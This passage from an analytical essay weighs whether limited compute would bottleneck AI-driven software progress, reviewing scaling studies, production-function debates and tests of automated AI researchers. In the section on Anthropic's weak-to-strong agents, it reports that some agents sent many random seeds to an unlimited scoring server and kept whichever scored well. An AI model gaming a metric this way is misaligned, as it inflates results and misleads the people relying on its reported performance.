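If the early-style Transformer is trained with 10^16 FLOP, its loss above the 1.9 floor is 74.9 × (10^16)^(−0.089), or 2.82. An LSTM reaches the same loss when 39.7 × C^(−0.067) = 2.82, which gives C = (39.7 ÷ 2.82)^(1 ÷ 0.067), or about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP. The LSTM needs about 14 times as much compute, so the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain is about 14. The same calculation at larger budgets gives much larger gains.

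| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Loss above 1.9 | Compute an LSTM would need (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.82 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14 |
| 10^18 | 1.87 | 6.2 × 10^19 | 62 |
| 10^20 | 1.24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 280 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.81 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1,400 |

The gain grows with compute, C, in proportion to C^(0.089 ÷ 0.067 − 1), or about C^0.33. Each thousandfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the gain by nearly ten, even though neither method has changed.

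The last row uses the paper's figure for a typical compute budget in 2023. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at that budget at 1,309, slightly less than these rounded curves give. They divide it into a factor of 352 for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers sized by Kaplan's rule, and 3.7 for the later correction to the Chinchilla rule, which trains smaller models on more text. Scale-invariant changes add a factor of 2.6, most of it an assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which brings the total to about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues measure each one's share by its logarithm, so the first two changes account for log 1,309 ÷ log 3,360, or 88%, of the total. Summaries written before the paper was revised, including Epoch AI's, give a total of over 20,000 for a somewhat larger budget.

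If this reconstruction is right, much of what looked like a steady supply of new algorithms came from running a few old ones with more compute. At 10^16 FLOP, the period's progress might amount to a factor of only 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would give in hardware over ten years. The measured pace also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage when compared with ordinary Transformers.

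### How far the curves can be trusted

Gundlach's team was itself compute-poor. Its final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs, and the LSTM runs stopped below about 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure relies on extrapolating the curves by five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. In every such test, though, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

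The slight difference between the two Transformers' exponents could also matter, although Gundlach and colleagues treat it as negligible. Taken literally, the fitted curves give the modern components a gain of 1.1 at 10^16 FLOP and 2.0 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but the models tested were too small to establish whether that growth is real.

Other parts of the estimate rest on assumptions. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap between the two. The group calculated the factor of 3.7 from a formula instead of measuring it in training runs, and assumed that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022. The group ran no experiments on data or post-training and covered nothing invented after 2023.

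It also took the factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models from earlier papers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies with much higher estimates, 7 at 10^22 FLOP and 20 at 10^20 FLOP. Within each study, the gain rises with compute. Classifying mixture-of-experts as scale-dependent would leave even less of the gain to attribute to the many small improvements.

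### A comparison at two sizes

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorted methods into "compute-independent" ones, which help about equally at every scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, whose main benefits come with more compute. From published results, it estimated gains of 20 to 50 for the Transformer, 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models and about 5 to 7 for sparse attention, which skips many pairs of tokens. It classified all three as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods had smaller gains, such as 1.7 for rotary position embedding.

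They then trained versions of GPT-2 with 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They measured the gain as the number of steps the unmodified model took to reach its final loss, divided by the number the modified model took to reach the same loss. When a modified model never reached that loss, they compared the two at the modified model's best loss.

| Method | Classification | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
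|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The paper emphasises the combined gain of 3.5, but that gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. On these numbers, the "independent" methods also depend on scale, giving smaller gains in larger models. FlashAttention computes the same result as standard attention, so its gain of 1.06 in the smaller model must come from rounding or chance, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The result for sparse attention in the larger model also contradicts the definition of gain, because its loss was lower than the unmodified model's (3.418 compared with 3.542), which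 should mean a gain above 1.

The evidence on compute-dependent methods is thin. The paper's first version tested only one, multi-query attention, which critics called a poor choice. Multi-query attention makes all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values in order to shrink the key-value cache when a model is running, a benefit that a test of training loss can't detect. Researchers can also predict the saving without a large model, since with 40 heads the cache shrinks to a fortieth of its size. The current version adds sparse attention, but its main advantage comes with very long inputs, which the test also doesn't cover.

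Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, summarises the work, to which he contributed, and concludes that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. But the paper's lower estimate for the Transformer, 20, comes from a translation model trained with only 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 17 minutes on eight H100s. Josephson also discusses the researcher Tom Davidson's objection that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than an independent researcher has. That fairly describes how companies work today, but it doesn't show that the same discoveries would be impossible with eight H100s.

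### Gains that don't reproduce

Scale is only one reason a promising result may not hold up. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 proposed changes to the Transformer in the same codebase at Google. They pre-trained a 223-million-parameter model with each change, then tested it on language understanding, summarisation and question answering. They also trained each version separately on translation.

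Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly minor, such as RMSNorm or a different activation function, or made the model slower or larger. Several other helpful changes were first developed in the codebase used for the tests, which suggests that success often depended on details of the code. The group asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its implementations, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct.

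A compute-poor group could have run this study. Pre-training one model took at most about 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP, or four hours on eight H100s. So the failures show that an experiment run by a method's inventors in their own code is weak evidence, not that small experiments are useless.

Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer changes. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 23 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 standard tests. Training the unmodified model three times from different random starting points gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, so a single result half a point above the baseline could easily be luck.

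Six changes seemed to help, but with 19 comparisons, a few will look good by chance. Only two passed a stricter test that allows for this. The stronger of the two was Softpick, which sets below-average attention weights to zero. The other was HybridNorm, which combines two ways of placing normalization in the network. When the team trained a HybridNorm model again with 3 billion parameters, all three attempts failed between steps 2,800 and 3,500. The team attributes the failures to a known instability that worsens as networks get deeper.

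The results at 3 billion parameters were otherwise encouraging. Seven changes that had scored above the baseline in the smaller model did so again, although chance could explain some of the earlier gains. Their order changed, with Softpick falling from first to sixth among the completed runs and a combination of two common components rising from seventh to first. The team trained the larger baseline only once, so an unlucky run would have made all seven changes look better than they were. But the smallest lead over that baseline was 0.9 points, more than chance would usually produce if the noise was similar to that in the smaller model.

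Zhao and colleagues also found that researchers who track only loss can miss a large drop in test scores. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, which weights each token separately, raised the loss by just 2.4% but lowered the average test score by 16 points.

The comparison at 1.2 billion parameters, including repeated runs, would take about two and a half weeks on a single machine with eight chips. Each 3-billion-parameter run used two such machines for three days. A compute-poor group could have done the 1.2-billion-parameter comparison and, given enough time, some of the 3-billion-parameter runs.

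### Weak baselines in optimizer research

Optimizers have a particularly long record of exaggerated claims. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) traced many of these claims to comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Many papers had copied their AdamW settings from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, a speedup as large as those reported for many new optimizers.

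The Stanford group tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and with up to eight times the amount of text the Chinchilla rule recommends. The best alternatives, including Muon, treat weights as matrices. They trained the smallest models up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW did, but the largest only 1.1 times as fast.

This is much lower than Moonshot's estimate of 1.9 for Muon, which came from models of similar size but with less text per parameter. If the decline continued at the same rate, Muon would lose its advantage at a few billion parameters. Yet Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have since trained far larger models with it. These companies could run better tests, so the decline probably levels off, although they may also have chosen Muon for its lower memory use and its efficiency with large batches.

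Batch size can also bias the choice of method. A parallel study found that other optimizers beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is largely because the study's most carefully tuned tests used small batches, which suit a machine with one to eight H100s. Wen and colleagues used batches at least four times as large, on the equivalent of about 12 H100s. A compute-poor group may therefore pick an optimizer that works best on its own hardware but not on a large cluster.

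Their results also cast some doubt on the two Transformer studies. Even similar optimizers can need very different settings: the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. Narang's and Zhao's teams kept almost all settings fixed for every change they tested. This is simple and avoids favouring anyone's invention, but it gives an advantage to changes that happen to suit the standard settings. Narang's team did try 25 configurations of one disappointing design, but none matched the ordinary Transformer.

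Colin Raffel, who worked on the 2021 study, defends small-scale research against the charge of irrelevance in *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry* (2026). He accepts that methods matter more at some scales than at others and often fail in new codebases. But he argues that most people who use machine learning work at small scale, so a method that reliably helps them is worth having even if it doesn't help at the frontier. He also argues that small budgets can force researchers to be creative, which sometimes produces methods that do scale. Mixture-of-experts models and the SwiGLU activation function, which did well in the 2021 tests, remain in use.

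Raffel mainly objects to the idea that academic research should serve industry at all. Some of his work aimed to help decentralised communities build models together, which was of little use to large companies. This is a good argument against judging academics by how often companies adopt their methods. It doesn't support step 3 of the argument about automated researchers, because research can be valuable without improving frontier models.

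### Better data as a rival explanation

All these experiments held the training data fixed while changing the model or the optimizer. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that data mattered more. Millidge points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes this to more data, and especially to data that closely matches the tasks models are tested on. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge was writing from experience and offered no measurements, but he proposed getting them by training both old and new model designs on both old and new data.

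Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which was filtered for useful text with a trained classifier. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

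At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7. As in Gundlach's experiments, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the two. Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, which comes to 15 over six years, while the product is 44.

This result is compatible with Gundlach's. Patel and Han's comparison starts in 2019 with a Transformer, so it excludes the switch from LSTMs, the largest gain in Gundlach's study. Gundlach's team measured loss on one dataset, so they couldn't detect the benefit of better data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reaches a similar view starting from nanochat, a program that matches GPT-2 at one six-hundredth of the training cost. As a guess, the essay attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better algorithms, 2.5 to software optimisation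 and 8 to better data.

Data may not matter as much in frontier models. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit most from careful selection because they have little capacity to spare for useless text, while a large model can absorb almost everything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same pages many times. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. However, Epoch AI notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

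The comparison may also underestimate the gains from model improvements. Patel and Han argue that many of these improvements were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible, by preventing instability or saving memory. A test at 10^19 FLOP measures almost none of that value.

If better data did drive most of the gains, the consequences for small groups are mixed. A run of 10^19 FLOP takes less than an hour on eight H100s, so small groups can test ways of filtering text with little compute. Patel and Han mention researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could do similar work, trying one dataset after another and measuring the result. But the one data method among Barnett's academic entries, finishing training on high-quality data, took as much compute as eight H100s provide in 15 months. Large developers also buy data that no small group could afford.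 Millidge estimates that two data-labelling companies each take in about $1 billion a year, mostly from AI laboratories.

### Gains that small experiments can't detect

Sanderson's and Gundlach's studies both attribute the largest gains to methods that depend on scale, but they define that dependence somewhat differently. In Josephson's summary, a compute-dependent method brings little or no benefit until the model is large. In Gundlach's paper, the gain only has to change with compute, and it can already be large in a tiny model. The Transformer's gain was 14-fold at 10^16 FLOP, which eight H100s can perform in about three seconds. A compute-poor group running the same experiment would have seen that the Transformer was an improvement, though it would have greatly underestimated the gain at larger scale.

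The 88% figure is therefore not the share of progress that required large experiments. The switch to the Transformer accounts for 72 of those 88 percentage points. The Chinchilla correction accounts for the rest. It was harder to detect in small experiments, because the Chinchilla and Kaplan rules perform about equally well at the sizes Kaplan's group tested. Multi-token prediction is a clearer example of a gain that small experiments miss, since it made the smallest models worse. Reinforcement learning for reasoning is another example when the base model almost never finds a correct answer. Zhao and colleagues may have encountered others. Two designs whose inventors reported benefits in much larger mixture-of-experts models did badly at 1.2 billion parameters, although one of the Tencent versions left out part of the original method.

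Some gains fall between these cases because they exist at small scale but are hard to tell from noise. Suppose a method's gain is 1.05 at 10^18 FLOP and grows by 10% with every tenfold increase in compute. It would be about 1.16 at 10^19 and 2.05 at 10^25. If a single comparison has a random error of 5 percentage points, averaging four comparisons cuts that to 2.5. Running four comparisons at both 10^18 and 10^19 takes 16 training runs, or less than eight hours on eight H100s. The group would then have good evidence that the method helps, but its estimate of how fast the gain grows would still be so uncertain that the gain at 10^25 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.

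More compute per experiment makes it easier to find methods whose advantage grows with scale. Forethought gives the example of a world where nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly overlook it. If compute stayed fixed, they would have to recognise the next such method while its advantage was still small. Automated researchers could help by repeating small runs until the noise averages out, but repetition can't reveal a benefit that appears only in larger runs.

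## Economic estimates of how far research labour can replace compute

If the number of automated researchers grows while the stock of chips stays fixed, progress speeds up only as far as extra thinking can replace the experiments they lack the chips to run. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs produces. People who study AI progress have borrowed one that economists use for factories, but they disagree about what it implies, mainly because nobody has a good estimate of one of its parameters.

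### The production function and its ceiling

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, applies the formula to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1 ÷ ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute, and L is research labour, human or automated. All three equal 1 today. The weight α reflects how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ determines how easily one can replace the other. With compute fixed, enough labour can produce any pace of progress if ρ is zero or more. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and compute limits the pace however much labour is added.

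The limit follows directly from the formula. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so only the compute term remains:

maximum Y = K × α^(1 ÷ ρ)

Davidson weights the two inputs equally. With compute held at today's level and ρ = −0.2, the maximum pace is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's. With ρ = −0.4, it is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 6 times today's. The table shows how the pace approaches these limits.

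| Labour, compared with today | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 18 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 | 109 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1,024 | 32 | 5.7 |

With ten times the labour, all four values of ρ predict roughly the same speed-up. A company whose automated researchers doubled or tripled the pace of progress would therefore learn little about the ceiling on the speed-up.

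Raising compute's weight from 0.5 to 0.7 would also lower the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 from 32 to 6, the same as for ρ = −0.4 with equal weights. The table doesn't account for the chips that automated researchers would take from experiments. If they took half, K would be 0.5 and every ceiling would halve.

### Epoch AI's argument and Davidson's reply

Researchers at Epoch AI used the formula to argue against a software intelligence explosion, in which automated researchers improve AI software faster and faster without new hardware. In the passage that Forethought quotes, they concede that nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research. But inputs are complements in much of the economy. One study of US manufacturing estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7, meaning that when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital, firms use 0.7% more capital per worker. Since σ = 1 ÷ (1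 − ρ), this corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. The Epoch AI researchers concluded that an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

The compute ceiling limits the speed of progress but not the total amount. Progress fizzles out only if ideas also become harder to find, so that the compute-limited pace keeps falling.

Davidson doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. Economists typically estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. Long-run estimates of ρ also tend to be closer to zero, because firms reorganise over time to use whatever input is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research within weeks. Factory studies measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers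 guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best instead of its median. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if the median is right, better researchers alone would speed up progress by more than the 5.7-fold ceiling for ρ = −0.4.

Davidson puts the most weight on the argument that there are many ways to improve AI. The formula assumes that progress needs both labour and compute, but developers could extrapolate from small runs, design better experiments, improve the software around a model or have models generate better training data. It is enough for one of these routes to work with little compute. FlashAttention is an example of such a route, since researchers could check its output without training a large model. But a route also needs room for further gains, and more researchers can do little to speed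 up a GPU program that already runs close to its chip's peak speed.

A related argument is that more efficient algorithms expand the supposedly fixed input. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and that their number stays fixed. Davidson replies that this number has fallen considerably over the past ten years, because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not slow.

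Based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. That would put ρ between −0.2 and 0. The reasoning is partly circular because the two sides are disputing the height of the ceiling itself, and Forethought acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

### Scaling as a source of progress

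Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay on software progress, has a different objection, which is that existing models of an intelligence explosion may overstate researchers' contribution to software progress. These models attribute the progress to research effort, sometimes combined with experiment compute, but much of the measured progress may have come from using a few scale-dependent methods in ever larger training runs. If so, those gains would stop if training compute stopped growing.

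This also weakens Davidson's argument from history. Larger training runs could have kept measured progress high even as near-frontier experiments became rarer and researchers found fewer useful methods. The number of researchers also grew over those years, which could have hidden a bottleneck.

Some of Ho's analysis weakens the sceptics' case. Earlier models assumed that software became three times as efficient each year, but Ho estimates ten times, which would make an explosion more likely. Automated researchers might also avoid the bottleneck by improving data, for example by building better environments for reinforcement learning. This possibility matters more given the small-scale tests by Patel and Han, in which data contributed more than model design.

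Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts Ho's objection but argues that its effect is probably small. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, and the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model. The 2026 algorithms therefore appear 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scaling, the company should test the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 budget. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the resulting model, the gain is a factor of 2.5, which is lower but still large.

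These numbers are invented, but a correction of this size is reasonable for one year. If compute tripled, even the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would rise only 1.4-fold based on the curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues, or 1.6-fold based on the two gains Epoch AI quotes (6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP). Over a decade of scaling, the correction becomes very large. So Davidson may be right about companies' internal estimates, and Ho about public estimates that cover many years. Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle this.

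Ho's and Davidson's forecasts are closer than their arguments suggest. Ho gives about a 15% chance of software becoming 100,000 times as efficient within a year. In 2025, Davidson gave a 10% to 40% chance of a similar increase without new hardware.

### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity for AI companies instead of borrowing it from manufacturing. They collected 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for its research. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, such a company buys more of it per researcher, and the size of the response reveals the elasticity:

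log(compute ÷ researchers) = σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Economists call compute and labour substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The estimate was 2.58, so by this measure labour could easily replace compute, and a fixed amount of compute would not put a ceiling on progress.

They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, defined as its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

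An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose wages stay constant, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and a company gives each researcher 300 times as much of it. The elasticity is log 300 ÷ log 10, or about 2.5. Now suppose the company's training runs also became 1,000 times larger. A frontier-size experiment then costs 100 times as much, and the company can run 0.3 times as many per researcher, so the elasticity is log 0.3 ÷ log 0.01, or about 0.26. Compute became cheaper if researchers need a fixed number of operations, but more expensive if they need a fixed fraction of a frontier run.

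The distinction also affects Davidson's point about efficiency. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because they raise the effective compute of the research budget and of the frontier run by the same factor. A developer could still run more of these experiments, at least for a while, if it stopped making its frontier models more capable and studied versions of them that need less compute.

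Both estimates have serious problems. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed σ drastically, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input. The first result also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. One alternative method lowered σ to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes. If the inputs have equal weights, even a σ of 0.89 would allow progress more than 300 times as fast as today's, so complementarity alone doesn't establish a tight bottleneck.

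The second estimate rests on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which suggests a very different ratio. The error would matter only if the true ratio changed over time. Fixing the ratio also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never varies in the data, although the calculation is supposed to measure how companies adjust that number. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong".

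They also work out what the elasticity implies for an intelligence explosion, which they define as explosive growth in the quality of algorithms. In their model, better algorithms let the same chips run more automated researchers. If σ is below 1, the extra researchers eventually stop helping, and growth explodes only if improvements become easier to find as algorithms get better. In that case human researchers alone could set off an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible. But step 6 of the argument about automated researchers requires much less than an explosion. A ceiling of 32 would rule out unlimited growth but still allow a large speed-up.

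### What academia adds

Academia looks like a natural test of the formula because it has many researchers and little compute, yet has produced methods that frontier models use. Suppose academics had ten times a company's research labour and a thousandth of its experiment compute. With equal weights, the formula predicts very different results depending on ρ.

| ρ | Academia's pace, compared with the company's |
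|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.5% |
| −0.2 | 1.5% |
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.61, from Whitfill and Wu's first estimate | 320% |

Barnett's catalogue contains seven academic entries and 29 from industry, or about one to four. That ratio lies between the ratios in the last two rows, which seems to be evidence for weak bottlenecks. But the labour and compute figures are invented, the catalogue gives every method equal weight, and some academic groups had plenty of compute.

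Academia's successes depended on more compute than academics had, because companies paid for validation at scale. Moonshot's large runs established that Muon was worth using, and Meta's did the same for DPO. Even with better figures, an estimate that leaves out this compute will overstate how well labour replaced it.

Other errors work in the opposite direction. Academics choose topics they can publish, and most aren't trying to improve frontier models, so counting all their labour makes it look less productive than it would be if they were. Those who do work on frontier methods tend to pick problems that suit their hardware. Their success shows that some useful problems need little compute, but not that more labour could have solved the problems that need more.

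The most basic difficulty is that nobody observes the same researchers with more compute. With 1,000 GPUs, the FlashAttention group might have achieved little more, or found several equally important methods. Comparing it with a company team can't settle this, because the two also differ in talent, goals and access to unpublished knowledge. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity. A lottery for extra time on a public computing programme would be another option, but it would measure the value of a few more GPUs, not of a frontier company's cluster.

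The academic record is evidence against the most extreme view, that labour and compute are perfect complements. If they were, the academics in the example would progress at a thousandth of the company's pace. The methods academics have contributed are hard to reconcile with such a slow pace, unless nearly all the progress came from companies' validation of those methods.

### Evidence from late 2026

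In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling laws, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is less than outsiders had usually assumed. This weakens the case for Ho's form of the bottleneck, at least for Anthropic, because it suggests that models can keep improving without enormous training runs.

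It is much weaker evidence that labour can replace experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, this is because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need large amounts of it. A company can limit the size of each training run while using far more compute for experiments, and K in the production function measures only the compute used for experiments.

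Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, tries to separate the two inputs. METR had estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for them, and uses a formula in which ρ is zero:

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

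If AI assistance quadrupled effective labour, progress would be 2.1 times as fast with the old amount of compute, and four times as fast if the company quadrupled its compute too. Counting the added compute separately reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to less than half. The exponents are assumptions, so this calculation doesn't measure ρ, but it shows how easily an observer could mistake the effect of more compute for that of more automated labour.

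Data on OpenAI's pre-training raise the same problem. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, using the company's measurements of their loss (prediction error) on a fixed sample of its own code. Excluding an unreleased internal model, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead.

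Automated research could explain the change, but so could more ordinary causes. The LessWrong user gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also struggled to scale up pre-training during those two years. Once it solved that problem, it could have applied the accumulated research and used much more training compute within a few months. In that case, labour, algorithms and compute would all have changed together, so the loss curve can't be used to separate their effects.

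Pre-training loss also doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but 机器之心 gives their scores on Anthropic's combined capability index as 130, 132.9 and 140.5. The same report shows a smaller acceleration at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or 0.020 a year. By November its strongest internal model had reached 0.225, a decline about twice as fast as before, compared with a sevenfold change at OpenAI.

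## What automated researchers have achieved on small budgets

Company-wide figures mix the effects of more labour and more compute, but several groups have tested AI agents on set research tasks with small budgets. The agents improved small models quickly when a program could score every attempt. They did much worse on open questions, where they had to decide what was worth testing and when to start again. Step 5 of the argument requires automated researchers that can do the work that produced Muon and DPO, which took both kinds of skill.

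### Autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, set up an AI agent called autoresearch to improve nanochat, his code for training small language models. The agent edits the code, trains a model for a few minutes, keeps the change if the model's error on unseen text falls, and then tries another. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. The public version allows five minutes per run on one GPU. At that length, 700 runs would take 58 GPU-hours and cost $90 to $175 at the rental prices Denain and Wu assume.

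The agent worked on a 12-layer model, but gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) notes that its changes also helped a larger one. Together, the 20 changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to Data Science Dojo. That is a 1.12x speedup, or an average of about 0.6% per change, on code that Karpathy had already tuned carefully. The larger model was still small, and these accounts give only the combined effect, so some of the changes may not have helped it.

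Some gains from short experiments might not carry over to large training runs. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha describes another session, which lowered the error by 2.82% in 10.5 hours on an H100. Halving the batch size helped most. Smaller batches allow more updates in a five-minute run, but a company training on thousands of GPUs needs large batches and would probably have to undo the change. The agent also noticed that one set of weights lacked regularisation, which discourages models from fitting noise. That looks more like an ordinary oversight, so the fix is more likely to help elsewhere.

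Critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of programs that search automatically for better network designs and settings. He replied that those programs were far weaker than autoresearch, which uses a language model that writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can look things up online. The computing requirements give his claim some support. The 2019 search for a better Transformer would have taken an estimated 31 years on eight GPUs, although it looked for a new design and autoresearch mostly found better settings.

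### Training a strong model with a weak one

At Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem that people hadn't solved: how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. They measured success by the share of the performance gap a method recovers:

gap recovered = (new method − weak model) ÷ (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

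A new method that scores 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap if the weak model scores 60% and the strong model scores 80% when trained on correct labels. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion, so each fine-tuning run took less than two hours.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a test of which chat answers people prefer. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days. They worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, including compute. The comparison is tilted in the agents' favor because the researchers put in much less time and kept to known methods, while the agents could send unlimited answers to the scoring server. Some agents used this to try many random seeds and keep those that happened to score well.

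The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data. Another worked on mathematics but failed on programming because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were poor for code. Anthropic then used its production training system to test a method on Claude Sonnet 4 that had earlier recovered 0.78 of the gap. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. This method also needed good first guesses from the model, and the team suspects that its way of getting them was too simple. Even so, the $18,000 research project, whose results had looked excellent, produced no measurable gain in its only test on a commercial model.

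### Beating 28 researchers on small models

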